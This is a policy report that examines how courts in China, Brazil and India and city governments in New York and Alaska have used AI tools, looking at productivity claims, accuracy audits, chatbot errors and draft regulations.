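The figure counts only the cases that judges got through, not the quality of their judgments, so a judge who signed every draft unread would score very well. Checking whether the judgments were as good as before would require reversal rates on appeal, or reviewers who compared judgments without knowing which ones the model had drafted.

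The increase in cases per judge does not measure the effect of the AI either. The system went live in the middle of 2024, so the "before" year already includes six months of use. Courts across China also received 10.8 per cent more new matters in 2025, according to Zhu. Official accounts also give different starting points. The implied average for 2024 is 495 cases per judge, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives nearly 600 a year as the usual load, which would cut the increase to about 24 per cent.

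According to the academy's figures for the first three months, July to September 2024, Shenzhen's courts resolved 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the average per judge rose 48.5 per cent, from 33 a month to 49. If both figures cover the same cases, the number of judges counted must have fallen by about 12 per cent, either because fewer judges were sharing the work or because the court changed whom it counted. In either case, the software cannot be the cause of the whole increase in cases per judge.

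Judges' own accounts are more informative in some ways. Many resisted the system at first but accepted it after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases valued it for recalling details that a person might overlook. Judges who handle small loans mostly ignored it, because those cases need little reasoning. Some judges thought it was also weak on the hardest cases, though other company-law judges disagreed. The time saved probably varies a lot between types of case, and an average per judge does not show this.

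The SPC has added the system's functions to its national case-handling platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying them out, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The SPC could now test the system better by comparing these courts with similar ones that are still waiting for it. Liu expects the expansion to be expensive, and doubts whether it is worthwhile for courts in central and western China that have lighter caseloads and still keep many files on paper.

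### What litigants get

Litigants have gained mostly convenience. Many courts let people file cases, receive documents and follow proceedings on a website or a phone. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes how the Beijing Internet Court put these services inside the messaging app WeChat. The European Chinese Law Research Hub mentions robot guides in court service halls that answer questions about the court, look up case information and offer legal consultation. In Urumqi, a pilot system translates speech and documents for litigants from ethnic minorities, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025).

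Some courthouses also have machines that estimate a person's chances of winning, according to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* (2021). Such an estimate can save someone the cost of bringing a hopeless claim, but it can also discourage someone whose good claim looks unlike earlier ones. The public advice planned for Faxin would go further, with suggestions on mediation and litigation for a person's specific case. Alaska's court chatbot does not give legal advice of this kind.

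Research on the public's experience, all of it from before the language models, was cautiously positive. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarises a survey of roughly 1,000 internet users and interviews with over 100 people seeking legal aid. The researchers concluded that the technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes. Shi, Sourdin and Li (2021) wrote in *The Smart Court* that the technology had made access easier "to a certain degree".

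### Does the judge still decide?

In its 2022 Opinions on judicial AI, the SPC said that AI must never replace the judge's decision, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible. Users may opt out of AI services, and the systems must follow the state's Socialist Core Values. The Opinions are guidance that is not enforceable in court, and they do not specify whether courts must disclose their use of AI to the parties. Caixin Global (2026) reported that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

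It is harder to establish whether a judge who signs the ruling has really made the decision. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, which would reduce anchoring. Judges in Shenzhen already do this, but it carries a different risk. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, argue that a judge who has already reached a view gets back a well-organised argument for it, whatever the view was, and loses the chance to notice, while writing the reasons, that they don't hold up. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, and Liu calls the idea a worry rather than a finding.

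Other courts may not follow the Shenzhen order. CGTN describes a judge in Kunshan who generated more than 70 per cent of a draft judgment with one click after a hearing, and who was pleased with both "the reasoning and outcome". If the software proposed that outcome, the judge was reviewing a decision instead of making one. Three cases a day leave little time for thorough review.

Monitoring adds to the pressure on judges to follow the software. In the same 2022 Opinions, the SPC encouraged courts to use AI to warn of rulings that deviate from the usual standard and to look for irregularities in judges' work. Chinese judges also bear lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases. They may have to explain a departure from the recommended sentence but probably won't have to explain following it, so following it is safer even for judges who don't trust the software.

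Lim and Akdemir suggest that, in practice, judges could satisfy the software on paper and still decide as they like, but nobody has properly studied how often this happens. Doing so would protect judges' discretion and make the official adoption figures nearly meaningless.

The best-designed test of fairness is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which tested general language models as judges rather than the courts' own systems. The researchers assembled 177,100 sets of case facts covering 65 characteristics of a case and the people in it, and measured whether the rulings were inconsistent, biased, or less accurate for some groups than for others. Bias was strongest for demographic characteristics. This is a reason to run the same test on Faxin and the Shenzhen system, whose developers started from general models. Further training on court rulings might reduce or strengthen these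 biases, depending on the rulings.

### The case for the programme

Supporters have serious arguments, the strongest of which is consistency. Two people who commit the same offence in different cities should not get very different sentences, but China has thousands of courts, and the judges' abilities vary widely. At a consultation the SPC held in November 2026, one participant said that building the case database and the Legal Answers Net into the software would help people in different regions get equally good rulings. Lim and Akdemir explain that courts in Britain or the United States rely on the parties to find the mistakes in each case, while the Chinese system tries to make rulings reliable overall. This approach may suit a county court with few experienced judges, but it puts defendants with unusual cases at a disadvantage.

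Speed is also a reasonable argument for these systems, although the official figures support it only weakly. Outside Shenzhen, China Daily reports that 655 judges in Suzhou used an AI assistant on 132,000 cases, and that it roughly halved the time spent reading files and drafting in most of them. Delay also harms litigants, particularly those waiting for wages or compensation. The SPC has sometimes overstated this argument. According to The Decoder, an article in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering claimed that the smart-court system saved 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021.

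Software could also help judges resist local interference, such as a county official pressing for a favourable ruling. If it compared every ruling with the national pattern, a ruling made under pressure would stand out, and the judge could point to this as a reason to refuse. The argument is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here tested it. A system that exposes pressure from the county also gives the judge's superiors more control. Papagianneas and Junius conclude that this is part of the purpose, since automation strengthens the party-state's ability to intervene when it considers that necessary.

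Liu notes that many judges, in China and elsewhere, already use DeepSeek or ChatGPT privately, which puts confidentiality at risk. Liu argues that a model inside the court's own network is safer. This is probably the argument that applies best to other countries, because it doesn't depend on China's politics or caseload.

The SPC has become more careful about speed. According to 最高人民法院's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), its account of the November consultation, participants agreed that courts must put the quality of judging first and never pursue efficiency alone or rush to be first. They discussed draft rules on AI-assisted adjudication. Officials from other state bodies proposed adding a separate chapter on prohibited uses, along with ethical testing before a system goes live, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards.

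## What did the supreme courts of Brazil and India build?

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the Supreme Court of India both turned to AI because their judges have far more cases than they can read. In 2024 the Brazilian court issued 115,563 opinions, as Belli, Nunes and colleagues report in *Courting AI* (2026), while the US Supreme Court issued 60. India's courts have a backlog of more than 50 million cases. The Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026) estimates that judges would need over 300 years to clear it at the current pace. The Brazilian court had a working system in 2018 and has added three more. India's court presented its best-known system in 2021, but in early 2026 its judges still did not have it for everyday work.

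### One appeal's way through VICTOR

Brazil's constitution allows a very wide range of disputes to reach the Supreme Federal Court, and thousands of them raise the same question. Since a 2005 judicial reform, the court has been able to recognise that an issue has "general repercussion" and decide it once. Lower courts and administrative bodies must then apply the ruling to every case that depends on it. The court calls each such issue a theme. For many incoming appeals, staff first have to work out whether the case belongs to an existing theme.

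VICTOR helps with that task. The court developed it with the University of Brasília and named it after a former justice, Victor Nunes Leal. Case files may arrive as scanned images, so VICTOR first extracts clean text from them. A second model then identifies what kind of filing each document is. For this step, the project's researchers used a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognize short, informative patterns of words anywhere in a text.

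VICTOR then compares the appeal with the 27 most common themes. If it finds a match, it suggests that theme to a clerk, who decides whether the suggestion is right. If it is, and the court has already ruled on that theme, the lower courts apply the ruling to the teacher's case.

VICTOR doesn't generate text, so it can't invent a precedent, but it can miss a theme or suggest the wrong one. Missing a theme mostly causes delay, because a clerk has to find it by hand, as clerks did before. But if VICTOR suggests the wrong theme, the teacher could lose her appeal because the court would be answering a question her case didn't raise.

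Belli and colleagues think people are well placed to catch that second error. Before VICTOR, a clerk had to work out which of the court's themes, if any, an appeal depended on. Now the clerk can usually check whether it depends on one suggested theme, which is much easier. But a clerk who sees that the suggested theme fits reasonably well may never look for a better one, particularly if the better one is not among the 27.

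### Where the 95 per cent comes from

The usual figures for VICTOR are 95 per cent accuracy and a saving of about 22,000 working hours every half-year. Belli and colleagues take both from the court's own announcement of 30 August 2018, in which its president at the time, Cármen Lúcia, said that VICTOR was starting work. The saving can only have been a forecast, because the system had not yet been in use for half a year.

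The forecast is believable if staff used to read through long scanned files. Three classes of case relevant to VICTOR made up about 79 per cent of the more than 700,000 lawsuits that reached the court between 2014 and 2025, or roughly 25,000 every half-year. Saving 22,000 hours in that time would mean saving a little under an hour on each case, and would free about two dozen full-time employees. To confirm the forecast, the court would have to time the work with and without VICTOR.

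The accuracy figure is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many appeals belong to one of the 27 themes. If only five in every hundred did, a program that never suggested a theme would be right 95 per cent of the time. To judge whether such a system works, a court also needs to know how often its suggested matches are correct and what share of the appeals that do belong to a theme are found. The first matters more to the teacher and the second to the court's workload.

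It is unclear whether VICTOR still sorts appeals. Belli and colleagues mostly describe it in the past tense and refer to its "successor", so a newer system has probably taken over at least part of its work.

### RAFA, VitorIA and MARIA

The court considered VICTOR a success and set up a staff group under its presidency to develop more AI projects. RAFA, which followed in 2022, has the simplest task, identifying lawsuits that bear on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. By April 2023 it had found more than 2,500. A wrong label distorts the court's statistics but does not change anyone's case.

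The court announced VitorIA in 2023. VICTOR is a classifier, so it can only recognise themes that people have already defined and labelled. VitorIA uses clustering, which groups lawsuits with similar texts without predefined categories. This lets the court give similar cases the same ruling. The court can also use it to find that hundreds of appeals raise a question for which no theme exists yet. If the court then creates the theme, its ruling binds courts across the country.

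VitorIA can therefore influence which questions the Supreme Court takes up, a more consequential role than VICTOR's. It can also more easily make mistakes that go unnoticed. Lawyers who file the same kind of claim for many clients tend to reuse their wording, so two appeals can look almost identical but differ in the fact that decides them.

Belli and colleagues found less public information about VitorIA than about its predecessor, VICTOR, which researchers described in several academic publications. They suggest this may be because the court developed VitorIA in-house. That is plausible, since university researchers have to publish and court staff don't. But the explanation rests on a comparison of two systems, and RAFA is a partial counterexample because its code is publicly available on GitHub. A court can publish a system it develops itself, but without a university involved, somebody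 at the court has to decide to do so.

MARIA, released at the end of 2024, was the court's first system built on a language model. Its name is a Portuguese acronym for a module that supports drafting with AI. The court gave it three tasks at the start:

- drafting summaries of the justices' votes, in a format the court already used
- summarising the facts in appeals
- preparing a first analysis of petitions in the class called *reclamação*, in which the court already has an established precedent

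Accounts differ on whether the court's own team or a contractor built MARIA. Belli and colleagues, who give the more specific account, report that a private company developed it after an open call for bids, under terms that transfer all rights and the source code to the court. That transfer may explain the confusion. Under Resolution 615, the court counts as MARIA's developer either way.

Owning the source code does not necessarily mean owning the language model, because the code may only cover the software that sends documents to a model and formats the reply. Belli and colleagues consider it unlikely that the court could build such a model from scratch, given the cost, the data required and the fact that a few foreign companies control the necessary computing power. They worry that MARIA makes Brazil more dependent on those companies, although technological autonomy has been an objective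 in the country's constitution for over three decades.

Belli and colleagues' main objection is that even an error-free summary can shape the ruling, because it determines which facts the justice reads first, or at all. A first version can act as an anchor, as with the sentencing recommendations in Shanghai. They add that the public may begin to doubt the court's legitimacy if nobody can tell what part the justices played, even when a justice has approved every decision.

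The court issues more than 100,000 opinions a year, and its eleven justices were already relying on staff to read files and write drafts, so MARIA replaces some of a clerk's selection of facts, not a justice's own reading. But a justice can ask a clerk why a summary omits a fact and get a truthful answer, or teach the clerk to do better next time. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may not be the actual reason. Checking MARIA's summaries and the clerks' against the full files, without the checkers knowing which is which, would show whether MARIA selects facts as well as the clerks do.

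### What Resolution 615 requires

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) approved its first rules on AI in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Resolution 615 replaced them in July 2025, 120 days after its publication, and gave courts until March 2026 to adapt their existing systems.

The CNJ sorts uses of AI into high and low risk and bans others outright. Courts may not use a system whose results a person cannot review. They may not assess people's personality or behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime, or rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. They also may not use biometric patterns to recognise emotions.

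The line between high and low risk is unclear. Drawing a conclusion about how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts is high-risk, but the low-risk list includes a task that prepares for a high-risk one. If MARIA's first analysis of a *reclamação* is that a lower court departed from a precedent, it looks like a high-risk conclusion about how the precedent applies, but it looks low-risk if the justice treats it as preparation for that conclusion. A court that wants to avoid the stricter duties has an incentive to classify its AI tasks as preparation.

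CNJ rules discourage a court from developing a system that another court already has. Courts must register their AI systems on a shared platform, Sinapses, and must register high-risk ones before development starts. They may use commercial or open-source tools but should avoid becoming technologically dependent. They may not train models on sealed files without first removing identifying details, the step that delayed Germany's GSJ.

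Judges may subscribe privately to a commercial model only if their court does not offer a tool trained and adapted for the judiciary. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. The losing party may therefore never learn that a model helped write the ruling, although an auditor could find out.

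Resolution 615 contains no article exempting the Supreme Federal Court, although some accounts say it does, and the CNJ wrote the rules for the judiciary as a whole. The exemption most likely follows from the constitution as the court interprets it, since the court ruled in 2005 that the CNJ has no authority over it. The same person presides over both bodies, so the court may well follow the rules in practice. But it can also decide not to, and outsiders would most like to see the rules cover VICTOR, VitorIA and MARIA.

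### What the other Brazilian courts use

In November 2025 the council asked Brazil's state, labour and federal courts about their AI projects, and 51 replied. The Supreme Federal Court was not among them. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counts 157 projects running in 2024 and 2025, and 33 courts with at least one system in operation. The courts could name more than one generative model:

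| Model | Courts | Share of the 51 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini (Google) | 24 | 47.1% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 21 | 41.2% |
| Own model or other | 12 | 23.5% |
| Llama (Meta) | 10 | 19.6% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9 | 17.6% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 7 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 5.9% |

These answers do not show how many courts have their own model. The 23.5 per cent includes both courts that built something and courts that use a product missing from the list, so the share with a home-made model may be much smaller. But a court that runs Llama on its own machines also has its own model, and it is counted under Meta.

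The answers about licences are clearer. Just under 55 per cent of the courts had bought institutional licences, and 21.6 per cent used a solution developed internally. The remaining 12 courts relied on personal accounts, half of them free. Personal accounts are the riskiest arrangement for confidential files, because the court has no contract with the provider and cannot see what staff upload. They are also the hardest to regulate, and 45.1 per cent of the courts had no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI.

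In the survey, 31.4 per cent of the courts said they automatically logged the use of generative AI in decisions, as Resolution 615 requires, and another 35.3 per cent said the question did not apply to them. Among the 33 courts to which it did apply, 16 had automatic logging, four were developing it and 13 had none. About half of the courts where a model might have helped to write a ruling therefore had no automatic record of which rulings those were, though existing systems had until March 2026 to comply.

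Most survey respondents work in IT, and courts reported on themselves, so the answers probably reflect official projects better than how individual judges use AI. Respondents rated the shortage of specialised staff, money and hardware as the most serious obstacles. They also worried about depending on outside suppliers, but a court that lacks engineers and machines has few ways to avoid this. About a quarter had no AI team. The CNJ recommends shared cloud infrastructure and more exchange of finished tools between courts, which would spread the cost of a court-run model over dozens of courts.

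### SUPACE, announced in 2021 and still experimental

S. A. Bobde, then India's chief justice, launched the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency (SUPACE) on 6 April 2021. It was meant to help judges get through long case files, and the Blavatnik School of Government describes four parts. The first converts the file, usually a set of PDFs, into searchable text. The second is a chatbot that gives a quick overview and suggests further questions, by text or voice. The third, called the "logic gate", extracts facts and arranges them under headings such as evidence and case law. The last is a word processor in which the judge can assemble the extracted material into a summary and dictate notes.

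Unlike Shenzhen's system, SUPACE was supposed to stop there and do no drafting. India's former chief justice said that it would not extend to decision-making. The objection to MARIA's summaries would still apply, since extracting facts also involves selecting them.

Four years after SUPACE was launched, a member of the upper house of Parliament asked about its status. The Ministry of Law and Justice replied on 20 March 2025, in *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025), that SUPACE was at an experimental stage. It said the court might deploy the system after obtaining graphics processing units and tensor processing units, the specialised chips that carry out the huge number of multiplications a modern AI model needs. The ministry gave the lower house the same explanation on 8 August, in *AI in Legal System* (2025).

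The latest official statement on SUPACE, in the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (11 February 2026), is that the tool "is not yet deployed for regular judicial use". The same document lists SUPACE among the tools supporting courts, and other descriptions imply that judges already use it. The statement that it is not yet in regular use deserves more trust because it is more specific, and particularly because it is less flattering.

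A lack of chips can hardly be the whole explanation for the wait, because some money was available. The third phase of the national e-Courts programme has a budget of 7,210 crore rupees (72.1 billion), of which the government set aside 53.57 crore for future technologies such as AI and blockchain. That is less than one per cent of the budget, or roughly €5 million, well under half of what the Netherlands is spending on GPT-NL. It would not pay for training a large model, but SUPACE does not need to train one. By the summer of 2026, engineers could run the large version of Switzerland's Apertus on a single graphics chip, and the Supreme Court of India has only a few dozen judges to serve. The wait may have more to do with procurement, or with doubts about the software, which dates from before ChatGPT. The ministry did not mention such doubts in either of its answers.

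### The tools Indian courts did get

Indian courts adopted other systems while SUPACE was delayed. The oldest is SUVAS, a translation tool that the Supreme Court launched in November 2019. The court writes its judgments in English, which Indian litigants often cannot read. By March 2026, SUVAS had translated more than 31,000 of these judgments into 16 regional languages, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The Indian government puts the number of languages at 18. Committees of the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee the quality of the translations.

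Several of the languages had no agreed words for English legal terms, and the Bar Council of India has been compiling a common glossary. Each translation carries a disclaimer that frees the Supreme Court from responsibility for mistakes in it. A litigant who can read only the translation therefore bears the risk of an error she has no way to notice.

The Legal Research Analysis Assistant, LegRAA, is closer to what SUPACE was meant to do. It analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material for judges. The Press Information Bureau says it does not recommend outcomes or draft judgments by itself. The Supreme Court has also worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on software that finds defects in electronic filings, such as a missing annexure, and 200 lawyers have been testing the prototype. Checking filings is a sensible place to begin because the lawyer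 can correct the defect and a false alarm does little harm.

Outside suppliers have gone much further. Nyaay AI, a commercial platform, serves the Supreme Court and 16 of India's 25 High Courts with tools for detecting filing defects, grouping cases and transcribing hearings. Adalat AI, a non-profit, had its transcription software in more than 4,000 courts across nine states by March 2026. Some courts report that it has shortened cases by 30 to 50 per cent. That is a surprisingly large effect for software that helps stenographers, and courts that adopt a new tool early may have been making other changes too.

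In March 2026 Adalat AI also launched a WhatsApp helpline with the AI company Anthropic. People can use it to check their case status, get summaries of public court documents and ask questions in Indian languages. So a non-profit and a foreign company were answering litigants' questions nationwide before the Supreme Court offered its own chatbot.

The court then launched Su-Sahayak, a chatbot on its website, on 11 May 2026. SCC Online's *Supreme Court Launches ‘Su‑Sahayak’ to Ease Public Access to Court Services* (2026) describes it as a guide to frequently asked questions and electronic services such as case status. ThePrint's *CJI Surya Kant announces ‘One Case One Data’ initiative* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant announced it together with a plan to combine data from all levels of the courts. Su-Sahayak helps people find information but does not advise them on their case,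 which limits both its usefulness and the harm it can do.

### The draft regulations of June 2026

Three weeks after that launch, the court published draft rules for AI and invited comments until 20 June. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and every lower court and tribunal.

Regulation 19 permits the use of AI for managing and scheduling cases, transcription, translation, legal research, summarising documents and removing names from judgments before publication. It also permits chatbots that help litigants use court services and understand procedural requirements. Each use needs prior written approval from a committee of judges or the national body above it, and named officers must supervise it. A committee can approve uses that aren't listed if it records its reasons.

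The drafters ask for human oversight of chatbots' "functioning". That presumably means monitoring the system, since no official could check each answer before a litigant reads it. The wording also limits chatbots to giving legal information rather than legal advice.

Regulation 20 contains the bans, which no authority may relax. No court may reach an outcome by algorithm alone or leave sentencing to a system without a human decision-maker. The regulation also forbids scoring people for flight risk, reoffending, bail or credibility, predicting how parties or witnesses will behave, and the surveillance of judges, lawyers or litigants unless a law specifically authorises it. The ban on using personal data for training is described as "absolute" but allows an exception with approval.

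Set beside Brazil's rules, the Indian draft is stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Use | India's draft | Brazil's Resolution 615 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising files, searching precedents | Permitted with approval and supervision | Low risk, with human supervision |
| Chatbots for litigants | Permitted, with human oversight | On neither risk list; the court must tell people that they are dealing with AI |
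| Predicting reoffending | Banned, along with all risk scoring | Banned where it rests on personality or behaviour |
| Applying the law to the facts of a case | Advisory only; the judge must evaluate it independently | High risk |
| Analysing patterns in past decisions | Permitted for court administration; no prediction of outcomes | Low risk, as support for the judge |
| Flagging rulings that depart from the usual pattern | Not mentioned; may fall under the ban on monitoring judges | Low risk, for internal use |
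| Recognising emotions | Not mentioned by name | Banned |

Brazil and India differ on software that flags unusual rulings. Courts in Jiangsu, China, already run such software, and Brazil's CNJ treats it as low-risk if it stays inside the court and is used to make case law uniform. In India, continuously checking each judge's rulings could count as surveillance. Both positions are defensible. The CNJ worries about two people getting different answers to the same legal question, while the Indian drafters seem more worried that monitoring could weaken judges' independence.

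The ban on any "unexplainable" system in a process that may materially affect someone's rights could be far broader than the drafters intended. They define a system as explainable if it can give the reasoning behind an output and the weight of each factor, in terms a litigant without technical knowledge can follow. No current language model reliably meets that standard. A model can write a fluent account of its reasoning, but nothing guarantees that the account matches the calculation that produced the answer. Read strictly, the ban would stop courts from using a language model even to summarise a file, although Regulation 19 permits summaries. If any plausible explanation were enough, the ban would achieve very little.

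Elsewhere the drafters lean towards adoption. They want courts to presume in favour of responsible AI use and to give written reasons for refusing a system. An officer who uses an AI tool has to check its output with reasonable care, but may skip the check after recording why. The drafters also plan committees that would develop AI tools for judges, so they assume that Indian courts will keep building some systems and buying others. Separate chapters cover suppliers' contracts, audits and complaints.

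The court had not adopted the draft by 24 November 2026, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called the rules a draft. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the association of lawyers who file cases at the Supreme Court sent in recommendations in July and urged caution.

Adoption would not put them into force everywhere at once either. The chief justice of India would have to set a start date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would have to set one for the courts below it. Until then, local rules apply where they exist. Kerala's High Court, for example, has had a policy for its district courts since July 2025. Judges and staff there may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved, may not use them as a substitute for legal reasoning, and can face disciplinary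 action for breaking the rules.

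## What happens when a government chatbot gives wrong answers?

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023 and took it down in February 2026. While it was online, journalists found that it described illegal conduct as legal, but the mayor kept it running. City auditors also examined how officials counted its mistakes. Courts and governments elsewhere have since built similar systems more slowly, with better results so far.

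### MyCity and the law on tips

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran the chatbot as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together on one website. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI service, and the city never had its own model. The city promised answers based on more than 2,000 official web pages for businesses.

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, and the local news site THE CITY published their tests of the chatbot on 29 March 2024, in an article also available as HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The journalists asked questions a small business owner might ask. The chatbot wrongly answered that employers could take some of their workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept. It also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal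 housing subsidy for people on low incomes. That is illegal in New York except in rare circumstances. Ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question about vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single wrong answer can be due to chance. But a chatbot that was right half the time would give ten wrong answers in a row only about one time in a thousand, so something in the system was reliably producing this wrong answer.

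These answers posed the greatest risk to people other than those who asked. An owner who kept the tips might eventually have paid a penalty, but the waiters would have lost the money first, without ever seeing the chatbot.

Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the errors and left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes how officials defended it. The mayor's chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, whose directions were bad at first and later improved. At a panel that March, the commissioner for small business services had brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit, then said, "That can't happen to government."

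The city's page had warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. The city then changed the warning to describe the chatbot as a beta product and ask people to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The warning was apparently missing from the model's instructions. When The Markup's journalists asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered: "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

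Such a warning does little for a restaurant owner, whatever its effect on the city's legal liability. An owner who knows which page to check the answer against could have read that page instead. Links to the sources help more, and the city's page did point users to them, but if the chatbot based its answer on the wrong page, a link to that page won't correct the error.

At a council hearing in October 2024, an OTI official said that upgraded models had reduced the errors, but could not say by how much, or what tests the city had run before the launch (citymeetings.nyc transcript, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*). Five months later the city extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general, using content from 311, its information line.

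### Two ways to count the same answers

The city's Comptroller, an elected official who audits its agencies, published an audit of MyCity on 30 December 2025. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Seventy users rated the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of the ratings were negative.

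OTI replied that negative feedback was only about 2.25 per cent. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 thumbs-down, because 50 divided by 2,200 is 2.3 per cent and 50 divided by 70 is 71 per cent. The city was treating everyone who didn't click as satisfied, and the auditors were right to object. The 71 per cent doesn't measure how many users were dissatisfied either, because only about 3 per cent left a rating, and annoyed people are probably more likely to leave one. Users also can't recognise a confident wrong answer about a law they don't know, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the answer was accurate.

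The dispute over accuracy is more important. OTI claimed that over 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers were accurate each week, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that OTI had divided accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions asked. When the auditors divided by all the questions, accuracy for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent.

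As an illustration, take 2,200 questions. At 95 per cent accuracy, about 110 of them go wrong. At 84.8 per cent, about 334 do, which is three times as many. (The real numbers would differ, since the 2,200 questions cover two months and the auditors' rates only one.)

If the same week scored 95 per cent on OTI's count and 84.8 per cent on the auditors', OTI had recorded only about 89 of every 100 questions (84.8 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.89). The audit does not explain what happened to the other 11. Some users may have got an error message or given up waiting. In OTI's own speed tests, the slowest tenth of replies to 311 questions took more than 12 seconds. The people who asked the missing questions didn't get help, though they weren't given wrong answers.

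OTI's rate also excluded answers that its reviewers marked "Room for Improvement". An answer that gave the general rule but omitted the exception would presumably fall into that category.

The chatbot also failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that OTI had analysed and that it should have answered, including who the current mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It isn't clear how OTI picked the 48, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot refused half of all reasonable questions. But OTI measured accuracy "in its generated responses", which can stay high even when the chatbot refuses to help many of the people it is meant to serve.

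In one of their own tests, the auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. It replied that it had no information and only knew about New York City government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. OTI's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent answers, probably because a reviewer who reads each logged answer once can't see whether the chatbot would answer the same question differently the next time.

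OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to test the chatbot systematically for flaws, which OTI said it already did. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The agency was much more careful with MyCity's childcare portal, arguing that state rules prevented the portal from checking applicants' income and children's ages, even though 46 per cent of the applications turned out to be ineligible. The auditors thought a simple alert would have been legal.

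Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon proposed cutting the chatbot to save money, calling it "functionally unusable". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), he put its cost at around half a million dollars, though building the foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. If people had always used it at the rate of summer 2025, half a million dollars would come to about $16 a question. This estimate is rough because usage may have been higher when the chatbot was in the news, but $16 is a lot for an answer that the business owner then had to check. MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million.

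Neither the journalists nor the auditors tried to find out how many owners acted on a wrong answer, so the harm the chatbot did is unknown.

New York kept using AI after that. Its 311 app now sends users to an AI search, which failed to find the right page when a reporter typed in "sewer backup", though that was only one query (Donnelly, 2026, *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*). A broader state audit in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). In October the Mamdani administration proposed a rule that would require companies using automated customer service to disclose it, let customers talk to a person, and avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).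 The proposal is aimed at businesses, not at city services such as MyCity's chatbot, which would have had trouble meeting the last requirement.

### Alaska and Nevada

The Alaska Court System planned to spend three months on its probate chatbot, AVA, but spent well over a year. Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, had wanted a cheap version of the state's family law helpline, where court employees talk callers through their own situation. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) quotes Marz as saying that the team gave up this goal because it wasn't confident that bots could work that way. The courts settled for a tool limited to probate and their own web pages.

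Even with that restriction, early versions made things up. When asked where to find legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. The team had this problem with every model it tried. Runyon (2025) reports in *Chatbots for justice* that the team had been comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, both now old. Test users also complained that AVA kept offering condolences, which people settling a relative's estate had already heard enough of, so the team removed them.

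The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. Staff checked each answer by hand, which took so long that they cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage. The shorter list mixes questions AVA had got wrong before, complicated questions, and basic ones that people are likely to ask often.

A list of 16 questions can miss a lot. If a chatbot gets one question in ten wrong, the probability that it answers 16 randomly chosen questions correctly is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19 per cent. For 91 questions, it is about 1 in 15,000. Alaska's list is better than this calculation suggests, because the questions were not random and including known failures makes the test harder. The list is useful for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work, but the court can't use it to work out how often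 AVA is wrong. NBC News gives no error rate for either list.

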